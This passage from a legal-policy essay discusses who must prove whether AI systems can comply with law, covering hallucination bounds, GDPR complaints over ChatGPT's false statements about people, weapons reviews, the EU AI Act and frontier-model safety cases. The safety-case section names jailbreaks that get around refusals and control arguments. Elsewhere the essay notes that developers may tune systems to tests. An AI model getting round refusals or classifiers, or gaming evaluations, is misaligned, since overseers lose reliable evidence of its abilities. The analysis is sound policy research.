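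The bound covers only arbitrary facts like these. It gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule, or about facts that the training text repeats many times.

The result also does not apply to models that are not calibrated in this sense. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe hallucinations as ordinary classification errors. A model that cannot distinguish true statements from false ones will produce some false ones, for much the same reason that the heat sensor's munition hits buses. They argue that the problem persists through later stages of training because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday improves the expected score. If a wrong answer instead lost three points, guessing would improve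 the expected score only when the model was more than 75% likely to be right.

*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the paper, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain. It also says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. These statements are compatible, since a model that gives only the birthdays it has read makes no errors but answers only 80% of the questions. As with the heat sensor, the remaining limit is on usefulness, and a search engine can raise that limit by supplying the missing birthdays.

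### The complaints against ChatGPT

noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, has made something very like the incapacity claim about ChatGPT. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires, in Article 5(1)(d), that personal data be accurate, and that organisations take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that are not. In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure. According to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), ChatGPT had repeatedly given him a wrong date for his own birthday, and OpenAI had refused to correct or erase it, saying that correction was not possible. noyb concluded that companies are "currently unable to make chatbots like ChatGPT comply with EU law".

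Kalai and Vempala's bound covers rarely mentioned facts such as this birthday, so the error is not surprising. But the bound does not support noyb's conclusion, because a chatbot can avoid making a false statement about the complainant by telling users that it does not have the necessary data. noyb itself objected that ChatGPT gave a wrong date instead of doing so.

The second complaint, which noyb filed in Norway in March 2025, concerns a much worse error. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but the story correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that it was still reviewing the complaint, which it said concerned a version of ChatGPT since improved with online search.

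noyb partly confirms this. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), ChatGPT now searches the internet when someone asks who a person is, and it has stopped calling Holmen a murderer. For that question, then, a working configuration exists. noyb's request to the regulator also fits poorly with a claim of incapacity, since it asked for an order that OpenAI fine-tune the model "to eliminate inaccurate results". There would be no point in ordering a repair that nobody could carry out.

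noyb's better argument is about what the law covers. OpenAI had told it that the company could block certain data from appearing in response to certain prompts, but could not correct them. noyb replies that the GDPR applies to data inside a system just as much as to data that the system shows people, so hiding a falsehood does not cure it. If that is right, filters and search tools leave the breach in place, and only a change to the weights counts. The unlearning experiments of Deeb and Roger lend this some support, because the methods they tested mostly made facts harder to reach without removing them. However, noyb accepts that retraining the whole model might remove the data. Retraining is very expensive, but a company that can do it is not incapable of complying.

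It is also unclear whether there was anything to remove in Holmen's case. Meyerdierks and Jansen pointed out in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) that a hallucination is new content, not a copy of an error in the training data. A wrong birthday might be stored in the weights in some form, but the murder story may not have existed until ChatGPT wrote it. They also question whether every hallucinated statement about an identifiable person is personal data, and suggest that this depends on whether it comes across as fact or fiction. If it is not personal data, the accuracy duty does not apply.

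### What regulators and courts have decided

No authority had ruled on either complaint by late 2026. OpenAI has had an establishment in Ireland since February 2024, which under the GDPR generally makes the Irish Data Protection Commission the lead authority. The Austrian authority first tried to get the two sides to settle, according to *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, noyb's log of the first case. In September 2024 it decided that the case was not Austria's alone, and by January 2025 the complaint was with a unit of the Irish commission. The commission had also taken the lead on Holmen's complaint by the end of June 2025, and noyb still listed that complaint as pending twenty months after filing. The first complaint was still pending after two years and five months, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, noyb's list of AI cases.

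In separate proceedings in 2024, a task force of the EU's data protection authorities considered OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT's text may be biased or made up. It welcomed the warnings but found them "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can't be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance* reported. This finding leaves open whether other measures would be sufficient.

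Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for several breaches connected with the launch of ChatGPT. Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, explains that the Garante regarded the breach of the accuracy duty, unlike the others, as still going on when OpenAI set up in Ireland, so it sent that part of the file to the Irish commission. Finding that a breach was still going on does not show that OpenAI was unable to fix it.

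The Court of Rome annulled the Garante's decision on 18 March 2026 without examining the alleged breaches, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). The court held that the Garante lost its competence once OpenAI had an Irish establishment. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the judgment, warns that this could leave no authority able to act on conduct from before February 2024, since Ireland had no connection with that conduct at the time. This problem should affect the accuracy question less if the breach did continue after the Irish office opened.

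Canadian regulators did rule on whether ChatGPT's inaccuracy broke their privacy laws. *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial authorities, examined ChatGPT as it ran on the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's tests had found between 20% and 50% of answers inaccurate, depending on the model and subject, and the company had never measured accuracy for questions about people. The federal office and Alberta's found that OpenAI had breached its accuracy duties, and British Columbia's found a breach where someone used the output to make a decision about a person or passed it to another organisation. Quebec's authority found no breach, because Quebec's accuracy duty applies only when information is used to make a decision about someone, and the evidence did not show that ChatGPT had done this.

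The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada noted that many experts believe hallucinations are inherent to language models. It did not conclude that ChatGPT was inherently unlawful, because the federal law requires information to be only as accurate as its purpose demands. More errors are acceptable in a wedding speech than in an assessment of a job application, so the tolerated failure rate, ε, in effect depends on the use. Most of the findings were about things OpenAI could change, such as warnings in small grey print and answers without sources.

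OpenAI then supplied figures for newer models. On a test of questions about people, without web search, accuracy ranged from 15.5% to 70% and averaged 41%. Declining to answer also lowers this score, so the remaining 59% were not necessarily false answers. On three sets of factual prompts, OpenAI reported hallucination rates for GPT-5-Thinking of 1.1% to 3.7% without web search and 0.7% to 1.0% with it. The federal office considered the accuracy complaint well founded but "conditionally resolved", though it noted that the search tool does not always run.

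Those rates are low, but the highest of them, for biographies, is an error rate per claim. If errors were independent, a biography with 20 claims would contain at least one error 53% of the time at a rate of 3.7%, and 18% of the time at 1.0%. That may be good enough for the wedding speech, but an employer would need to check such a biography before relying on it to reject an applicant.

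## Who has to prove what under existing rules

If a munition fails in 3 of 200 test encounters and the law allows a 1% failure rate, the test doesn't show whether the munition complies, but somebody still has to decide whether an army may use it. The burden of proof determines who loses if nobody can prove whether it complies, and the standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be.

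Existing rules differ widely on both:

| Rule | Who must prove | What | To what standard | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on weapons incapable of lawful use | Whoever says the ban applies | No permitted use is lawful | None stated | The weapon escapes the ban |
| Article 36 weapons review | The state that wants the weapon | Whether use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances | None stated | The state decides |
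| UK Automated Vehicles Act | In effect, the company seeking authorisation | The vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | "Acceptable" safety and risk | No authorisation |
| EU AI Act, before sale | The provider | A high-risk system meets the Act's requirements | Technical standards, where they exist | No sale |
| EU AI Act, after sale | Mainly the authority | The system breaks the rules or presents a risk | A finding after an evaluation | The system usually stays on sale |
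| EU Product Liability Directive | The injured person, helped by presumptions | Defect, damage and a causal link | Mostly national law | No compensation, unless a presumption applies |
| AI developers' safety policies | The developer | The model lacks a dangerous ability | Set by the developer | Stricter safeguards |

Only the weapons ban and the developers' policies require anyone to prove that no configuration of a system has a given property. Under the ban, the burden of proof falls on those who want to stop the system, and under the policies it falls on the company that wants to release it.

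### Weapons: states review their own

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". If its use would be unlawful in only some circumstances, the state can still acquire the weapon and restrict its use. A state reviewing the invented munition could approve supervised attacks in open desert and forbid attacks in towns, so the review can be useful even when the incapacity claim is false.

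According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the reviewer must be satisfied that a weapon is lawful in its "normal or expected circumstances and manner of use". This makes the set of configurations, C, much smaller, because the reviewer does not have to consider every possible misuse. But the army can't justify a weapon meant for street fighting by citing its use against a lone warship on the open sea.

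The ICRC infers that an autonomous weapon must be understandable, predictable and explainable, because otherwise the reviewer cannot anticipate what it will do. On this reading, inconclusive evidence counts against the weapon. But Article 36 does not state this, and it sets no standard of proof. In a 2021 draft, the chair of the Geneva expert group called for "sufficient confidence" about a weapon's effects, which leaves each state to decide how much is sufficient.

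The state seeking a weapon also judges whether it is lawful. Article 36 does not oblige the state to publish its findings, so outsiders may learn only that it approved the weapon, which tells them little about the evidence. Opinio Juris' *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) points out that military AI has no international verification regime like those for nuclear and chemical weapons, so national reviews are the main way for states to show that their systems are lawful.

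Few states appear to have a formal review procedure. SIPRI (2017), the Stockholm peace research institute, found that "only a very limited number of states" were known to have one, although more than 170 states are parties to the Protocol. That finding is nine years old, and some states may review weapons without publicising it. SIPRI also noted that Article 36 gives no concrete guidance on how to organise a review, and compiled existing national procedures to help other states set up their own.

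Lawyers disagree about whether customary law imposes the same duty on states outside the Protocol, such as the United States. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) examines this question, among others. The United States reviews its weapons anyway, as a matter of policy. Opinio Juris bases a duty to review on Article 1 common to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to respect the conventions and ensure respect for them. That duty would bind nearly every state. It also fits learned systems better than Article 36 does, because it is not limited to new weapons or to the period before use.

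### Weapons that change after approval

A learned system can change after its review, either because engineers retrain it between missions or because it continues to learn while in use. The ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again if machine learning changes how it selects or engages targets. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 provided only that states "should" review modifications with a "significant impact" on those functions or on the weapon's expected effects.

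It is hard to tell whether a modification is significant without testing it. A small change to the weights may have no effect in most situations but a large effect in a few. Showing that a version fails at most 1% of the time takes 299 trials without a failure. An army that retrains its munition every month and wants to show this for each version needs about 3,600 trials a year for a single configuration.

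The Lieber Institute post *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* discusses when retraining an approved US Army system on new enemy tactics should count as a substantial modification. It suggests that headquarters could review a base system once and let legal staff in the theatre of operations review later changes. This would be much faster, but the reviewers would work alongside the commanders who want the weapon. Another Lieber Institute post, *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, suggests learning from reviews of cyber weapons, which also change after approval.

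Lawyers cannot review a system that keeps learning and changing during a mission. The ICRC argues that if such learning prevents users from understanding or predicting the system, it may make the weapon indiscriminate by nature. The GGE on LAWS draft called on states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention. An army can avoid most of the problem by freezing the system's weights before each mission.

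### Vehicles: no permission without proof

Under the United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary may authorise a self-driving vehicle only if it is capable of travelling autonomously "safely and legally". "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means "with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". Parliament therefore accepted that an authorised car will sometimes break the law. The definition works like the tolerated failure rate, ε, but doesn't specify a number.

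The Act gives more guidance on safety than on legality. The secretary must publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or texting. The Act requires no such principles for judging whether the risk of traffic infractions is acceptably low.

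The incapacity ban does not apply to a weapon that has even one lawful use, but a self-driving vehicle's authorisation covers only the places and circumstances in which the vehicle passed the test. A car that can drive itself on motorways gets permission only for motorways, and its maker has to show separately that it can drive itself in villages.

A company with three failures in 200 trials would probably not be authorised if the acceptable failure rate were 1%, but it could run more trials. Putting the burden of proof on the company is sensible because it owns the vehicles and collects the data. For instance, an applicant with a record like Waymo's in Austin would have to report how many stopped school buses its cars had met, or risk refusal.

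The test has probably not been used to decide any cases yet. In August 2024 the official text still marked it "prospective", meaning not yet in force. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. PACTS's *Automated transport*, a page by a British road-safety council, records that government representatives were still discussing progress on implementation in July 2025.

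### The EU AI Act before and after sale

The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. Its main obligations fall on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls a safety function in a lift. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment and prepare technical documentation that shows the system meets the Act's requirements.

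Who checks this evidence depends on the system. *Article 43*, the European Commission's annotated copy of the provision, says that providers of biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, must involve an independent "notified body" unless they have fully applied the relevant technical standards. For the Act's other listed uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, the provider assesses itself. The provider therefore bears the burden of proof but often also decides whether it has met that burden.

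The requirements cover matters such as training data, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. They set no general compliance threshold for the system's actions, so a provider can meet them without estimating p(c).

The Act is more lenient about later changes than the ICRC would be for weapons. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that a learning system makes after sale do not count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance. This avoids much retesting, but only if the provider can predict what the system will learn.

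Once a system is on sale, most of the burden shifts to the authorities. Under the procedure reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, an authority with "sufficient reason" to think a system presents a risk evaluates it. If the authority finds the system breaks the rules, it orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the company does not do enough, the authority must itself restrict or remove the system. If neither the Commission nor another country's authority objects within three months, the measure counts as justified.

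A system can be withdrawn from the market simply because the company failed to repair a fault in time. The authority does not have to show that the fault is beyond repair, so a system that could comply after another year's work can still be withdrawn now.

Authorities also have ways to avoid an inconclusive case. A provider must demonstrate a high-risk system's conformity if an authority makes a reasoned request (artificialintelligenceact.eu). If the technical documentation is unavailable and the provider does not correct this, the authority can restrict or withdraw the system for that reason alone (European Commission, *Article 83*). Authorities can also require action on a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk (SpringLex, *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk*, 2024).

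Much of this cannot yet be used against high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for these systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

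The same regulation gives the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can order access to a system and explanations of it, and can impose daily penalties on companies that obstruct its investigations. If it finds no grounds for a non-compliance decision, it must close the case. An inconclusive investigation therefore ends in the company's favour, but the company can't easily secure that outcome by withholding evidence.

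### A ban that depends on missing safeguards

The 2026 regulation also added two bans to the AI Act, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They concern systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Selling such a system is illegal if generating this material is its purpose. It is also illegal if two things are true:

- The system's design makes such output a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification.
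- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output reliably and to correct misuse.

An authority could apply this ban by reproducing the output and then examining the safeguards. It would not need to show that the system always produces such images, or that nobody could make it safe. According to the regulation's preamble, developers may still build models with the underlying technical capability, and preventive measures are adequate if they are in line with the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the output. This suggests that providers will need evidence that their filters work.

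This is much easier to prove than the incapacity claim, mainly because it concerns the product as sold. If the product went on sale without a filter, the provider can't defend it by arguing that an untested one might have worked. The ban also targets output that has no legitimate use in most settings, so a provider can block it without making the product much less useful. A targeting system would lose more of its usefulness by avoiding its difficult decisions.

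### Compensation for defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on product liability, governs claims by people who have already suffered harm. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (changed from 9 December by a correction in May 2026). The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

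Suppose an app tells a user that a mole is harmless, and it turns out to be a melanoma. The user has no access to the app's weights or test results. But if the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court then presumes a defect in any of three situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
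- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

Perhaps none of these presumptions applies to the app. Even a good diagnostic program misses some cancers, so one miss is not an obvious malfunction, and the company may have disclosed everything and followed the rules. But the court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

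Three failures in 200 trials do not prove a failure rate above 1%, but together with other evidence, such as similar complaints, they might make a defect likely. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, but to do so it has to produce evidence that the product was safe enough. In practice, this could shift much of the burden from the patient to the manufacturer.

Courts had already accepted statistical evidence about groups of products. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a court could class pacemakers as defective if they came from a group with an unusually high failure rate. The patients did not have to prove a fault in their own devices. This reasoning suits learned systems even better, since every copy of a given version has the same weights.

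Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because its maker later released a better version, so an update alone does not prove that the old software was defective. But a manufacturer that controls a product's updates cannot escape liability by proving that an update introduced the defect after sale.

A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This could be an important defence for learned systems, whose failures are often hard to find before they happen. The relevant period includes any time after launch when the manufacturer still controls the product, so the defence may fail if better testing methods make the defect discoverable during that time.

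If the mole app is found defective, the patient is entitled to compensation for what it did in one configuration. Other rules govern whether anyone may continue to use the app.

### Frontier models: ruling out a dangerous ability

Developers of the most capable AI models face the opposite problem. They often want to show that a model is unable to do something, such as help an amateur to make a biological weapon. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments a developer can use into four kinds:

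- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control: it might have the ability, but outside measures would prevent the catastrophe.
- Trustworthiness: it could cause a catastrophe but would not.
- Deference: a credible AI adviser judges the system to be safe.

An inability argument has the same form as the incapacity claim. Let A be the set of configurations that an attacker could realistically create, d(a) the help that the model gives in configuration a, and δ the most help that is tolerable. The developer has to show that

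d(a) < δ for every a in A.

A is often larger than the set of permitted configurations, because attackers do not follow instructions. It includes prompts designed to get around refusals and, if someone could steal the weights, further training. Refusals of harmful requests in normal use are therefore weak evidence that a system can't do what was asked, since it may only be disposed to refuse.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a template for one such argument, using cyberattacks as the example. The developer first describes the ways someone could use the model to cause serious harm. For each one, the developer chooses proxy tasks that the model would have to manage, such as finding a particular kind of software flaw, and tests the model on them with suitable tools and prompts. If the model does poorly, the developer argues that it cannot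 provide dangerous help.

A developer doesn't have to test every complete attack if all of them require a certain step and the model can't do an easier proxy for that step, even with good elicitation. A regulator trying to prove that a weapon is incapable of lawful use rarely has such a shortcut.

The argument can still fail at any stage. The developer may have overlooked a route, the proxy may be harder than the real step, or the testers may have failed to bring out an ability the model has. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its model lacks an ability. If an elicitation method that would find the ability 95% of the time finds nothing, the probability of inability rises to about 95%. That might be enough in a lawsuit over a faulty app, but a 5% chance that a model can help people build biological weapons is still very high.

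### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

Anthropic's safety policy at the time based the safeguards a model needed on its abilities. For example, it required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it had not determined whether the model had reached the threshold that requires ASL-3 protections. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company explained that it had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4, so it was applying the protections as a precaution. In one of its trials, people drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model's help as with the internet alone.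 The protections included classifiers to block dangerous answers about such weapons and stronger security against theft of the weights. Anthropic ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

The decision depended heavily on the default. If a regulator had needed to prove that Opus 4 had the dangerous ability before requiring safeguards, the same evidence would have led to no new safeguards. The precautions were also relatively light, since Anthropic could still sell the model and the classifiers targeted a narrow range of requests. The decision would have been harder if Anthropic had had to abandon the model unless it could rule out the ability.

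Once a developer applies safeguards, it has to prove a claim about what attackers can do to the model and safeguards together, instead of one about what the model can do. It must show that its classifiers stop attackers and that its security protects the weights, which Clymer and colleagues would call a control argument. Testers can estimate how often a classifier misses known attacks, but a new jailbreak is another configuration they have not tested.

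OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry and activated the matching safeguards. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Clymer and colleagues had expected this shift, because an inability argument fails once models gain the ability.

These policies have the same weakness as Article 36 reviews, because each company chooses the threshold, runs or commissions the tests and decides whether the results rule out the danger. The EU now adds some outside supervision. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons. Providers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, commit to proceeding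 only if they judge these risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin for the limits of their tests. The AI Office can challenge that judgement, but it relies heavily on evidence the provider produces.

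## A burden of proof that regulators could apply

Existing rules differ on who bears the burden of proof, usually without a stated reason. A regulator deciding who should bear it can start by considering two possible mistakes: banning a system that could have complied and permitting one that could not.

### What each mistake costs

Let r be the probability, given all the evidence, that a system is incapable of compliance. Let A be the cost of permitting an incapable system and B the cost of banning a capable one. Permitting the system has an expected cost of rA, and banning it has an expected cost of (1 − r)B. A ban is the better choice if

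rA > (1 − r)B, which gives r > B/(B + A).

If a wrongful permission does nine times as much harm as a wrongful ban, a 10% probability that the system is incapable of compliance is enough to justify a ban. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%.

In *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, Kaplow (2013) derives the same rule for decisions about future conduct, such as licensing drivers, approving drugs and allowing mergers. A patient with a 30% chance of an illness cannot decide on surgery without knowing how much it would help if they have the illness and how much it would harm them if they don't. Similarly, a small probability of disaster may justify refusing a licence to a nuclear power plant. The usual civil standard, "more likely than not", ignores the size of these benefits and harms.

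The rule also determines how much evidence a ban needs. Suppose 2% of weapons like the one under review have no lawful use, which is odds of 1 to 49. A 10% threshold is odds of 1 to 9, so the evidence must be at least 49/9, or about 5.4, times as likely if the weapon has no lawful use as if it has one. If a search method finds a working configuration 80% of the time when one exists, a failed search is five times as likely for a weapon with no lawful use, which is slightly too little. If the method finds one 95% of the time, a failed search is 20 times as likely, which is enough.

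In a criminal trial, by contrast, a wrongful conviction is usually worse than a wrongful acquittal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* explains that if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 90%. A wrongful conviction over a drone strike could put an innocent commander in prison for years, and no verdict can undo the strike. Refusing a licence for the same drone can prevent future strikes, and the army can apply again. The same evidence may therefore justify refusing the licence but not convicting the commander.

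Punishment also affects people who have not yet acted, deterring some harmful acts but discouraging some useful ones, such as developing a weapon that would have spared civilians. Kaplow (2011) argues in *Burden of Proof* that the best standard for liability depends on this trade-off, and that the factors that determine the best standard have little to do with those behind the traditional ones.

The formula is only as reliable as the estimates of A and B. For a weapon, B includes the civilians who die because an army used cruder weapons instead, and people who disagree about autonomous weapons will disagree about that number. A low threshold is also hard to reconcile with the word "incapable", because a state that prohibited weapons that each had a 10% probability of being incapable would be wrong about nine in ten of them. The formula is easier to defend for a single use, because r is then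 the probability that the system fails too often in that use, and a wrongful refusal rules out only that use.

### An invented drone

Suppose an army wants to buy a drone whose classifier, trained on pictures of vehicles, decides which ones to attack. The law tolerates failure in 1% of encounters, and the drone must stop at least half of the armoured vehicles it meets. Its manual lists three configurations, and independent testers run 400 trials of each:

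| Configuration | Trials that ended unlawfully | Armoured vehicles stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Town, no human approval | 52 | 70% |
| Town, operator approves each strike | 14 | 60% |
| Open desert, no human approval | 12 | 70% |

Nine failures in 400 trials are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a configuration misses the threshold, so all three miss it. But 11 of the 12 desert failures happened in the 80 trials at dusk. By day the drone failed once in 320 trials. The daytime result is promising but inconclusive, because a drone with a 1% failure rate would do at least this well about 17% of the time. Nobody has tested the drone in snow.

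### The regulator proves incapacity

Under the incapacity ban, the regulator needs evidence about every permitted configuration, or a reason that covers them all, such as a limit of the sensor. The developer holds most of this evidence, including the weights, the training data and the results of its own tests, and has little reason to share it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that in audits of AI systems, the provider gains nothing by contributing evidence if the auditor presumes compliance and the law does not require disclosure. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the provider has to contribute enough to change the auditor's mind.

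The ban does not apply to the drone, because the failure of three configurations does not show that every configuration would fail, and the daylight trials suggest that one would comply. Lowering the standard of proof would probably not change this, since those trials also make it unlikely that the drone is incapable of complying. A rule designed this way seldom removes a useful weapon by mistake, but it leaves almost every bad one in service unless another rule restricts it.

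### The developer proves compliance

A licence shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who names a use and must show that the system complies in it. The evidence is a set of trials that resemble that use, and the developer has a strong incentive to run them.

After the first tests, the drone gets no licence. The developer then proposes to restrict it to open desert by day. Because the developer chose this restriction after seeing the results, the drone needs 299 new daylight trials without a failure. If it passes them and still stops enough armoured vehicles, it gets a licence for the desert by day, but not for dusk, towns or snow.

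Requiring a licence can keep out useful systems. If the drone's true daylight failure rate is 0.3%, it is well within the limit, but it has only a 41% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A planned test of 913 trials that allows up to four failures gives the same confidence, and the drone would pass it about 85% of the time. But these trials cost as much for a firm that sells ten drones as for one that sells ten thousand, which favours large firms.

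A regulator can reduce this problem by running a shared test range or by letting firms that use the same classifier pool their results. It can also accept less certainty where a wrongful refusal would be expensive. At 90% confidence, 230 clean trials are enough, and the drone has a 50% chance of passing them all. These measures don't help if nobody knows how to produce the proof. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that developers of very advanced AI show that the risk is below an acceptable threshold, but concedes that watertight safety cases may not be possible before they train such models. Requiring proof for a licence would then amount to a ban. A ban may be right if A is large enough, but lawmakers should know that they are choosing one.

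Another difficulty is that developers know more about their systems than regulators do. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines when a licensing scheme could deter every non-compliant provider and keep every compliant one. In its model, a provider pays a fee to enter the market, and test results determine how much it may charge. The regulator tries to set terms under which providers with non-compliant systems expect to lose money and stay away, while compliant providers remain. The paper proves that such terms exist if and only if the set of non-compliant systems is closed and convex. Convexity means that any random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant.

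A rule that requires both lawfulness and usefulness does not meet this condition. Suppose one version of the drone stops 90% of armoured vehicles but is too dangerous because it attacks unlawfully in 1.5% of encounters, and another is useless because it never fires. A drone that uses the first version in a random 60% of encounters and holds fire in the rest attacks unlawfully in 0.9% of encounters and stops 54% of armoured vehicles. It meets both requirements, although each of its attacks is as likely to be unlawful as one by the first version.

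Counting mistakes per attack instead of per encounter would close this loophole. But Singh and colleagues warn that a checklist of several requirements usually has the same problem. The regulator can refuse all such mixtures, but then it will also refuse some compliant systems. The scheme also depends on providers caring about losing money, and an army that reviews its own weapons may not.

### The burden shifts after listed failures

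One compromise is to divide the burden of proof between the regulator and the developer. The regulator lists configurations, including any that the developer nominates, and shows that each one fails. The developer then has a fixed period to produce a configuration that passes fresh trials and does enough of the system's job. If the developer can't, the regulator prohibits the system.

The drone failed in all three listed configurations, so the burden of proof shifts to its developer. If the developer does not respond, the regulator prohibits the drone everywhere, even though it might well have complied in the desert by day. If the developer proposes the daylight restriction and completes 299 clean trials, the prohibition does not apply. Applied literally, the rule would then exempt the drone from this ban in towns too. It would be better to exempt only the configuration in which the developer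 has shown that the drone complies.

The developer's failure to respond is evidence of incapacity because a developer with a capable system would usually find a working configuration. Suppose such a developer would find one 90% of the time, and the regulator initially puts the probability of incapacity at 2%. If the developer finds nothing, that probability rises to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1), or 17%, which is above the 10% threshold.

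This argument requires the developer to make an honest effort to find a working configuration. If it would find one only half the time, because the product is no longer worth much to it, the probability rises to just 4%. A developer may instead try too hard to pass, by tuning the system to the test or submitting a version it does not sell. Regulators also need the developer to cooperate and give them access to the model, because otherwise they cannot test it properly or confirm which version they have.

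*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) makes a similar criticism of AI developers' safety frameworks. Developers choose which kinds of risk to consider, set the limits and assess whether their own safeguards are good enough, so in effect they decide which risks society should tolerate. The best reply is to make the developer responsible only for finding a working configuration. The regulator would set the tolerated failure rate and the minimum usefulness, and independent testers would run the trials on a copy with the same weights as the product.

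### Barring effects that nobody can foresee

Lawmakers could also drop incapacity as the test and rely on something like the foreseeability ban. The evidence would then be about what users know, such as which conditions the testers covered, where the system failed and whether anyone can explain the failures. The developer holds much of this evidence, but the commander has to know whether it applies to the attack being planned.

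This design treats each use of the drone separately. In snow, nobody knows how the classifier behaves, so the commander is not allowed to use the drone. At dusk, users know that about one encounter in seven ends unlawfully, but they can't tell which one it will be. The same kind of uncertainty applies in towns. By day in the desert, the drone has a good record, and users know to stop before dusk.

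The main objection is that the rule is vague about what counts as foreseeing the effects. If knowing a failure rate is enough, the rule permits using the drone at dusk, and only the general duties of distinction and proportionality restrict that use. If users must be able to foresee each failure, the rule bars the drone even by day, because nobody can explain the one daylight failure.

A regulator could make the rule more precise by setting a maximum failure rate for each condition and requiring the drone to stop attacking outside the tested conditions. The rule would then be very similar to a licence, except that a commander would apply it before each attack. The daylight record would again be inconclusive until the drone had completed the extra trials.

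The four designs give different results for the same drone:

| Design | After the first tests | After 299 clean daylight trials |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator proves incapacity | No ban | No ban |
| The developer proves compliance | No licence | Licence for open desert by day |
| The burden shifts | Ban everywhere, unless the developer responds in time | No ban |
| Users must foresee the effects | No use in towns, at dusk or in snow; desert by day unclear | Desert by day allowed; other uses still barred |

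The extra trials make no difference under the incapacity ban, but they reverse the result when the burden has shifted. If wrongful permission is by far the worse mistake, a licence seems the best of the four for a new weapon, because a licence does not permit untested uses. Shifting the burden makes more sense for a system that people already use and depend on, since the regulator must first show that something is wrong.

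### The law-following AI proposal

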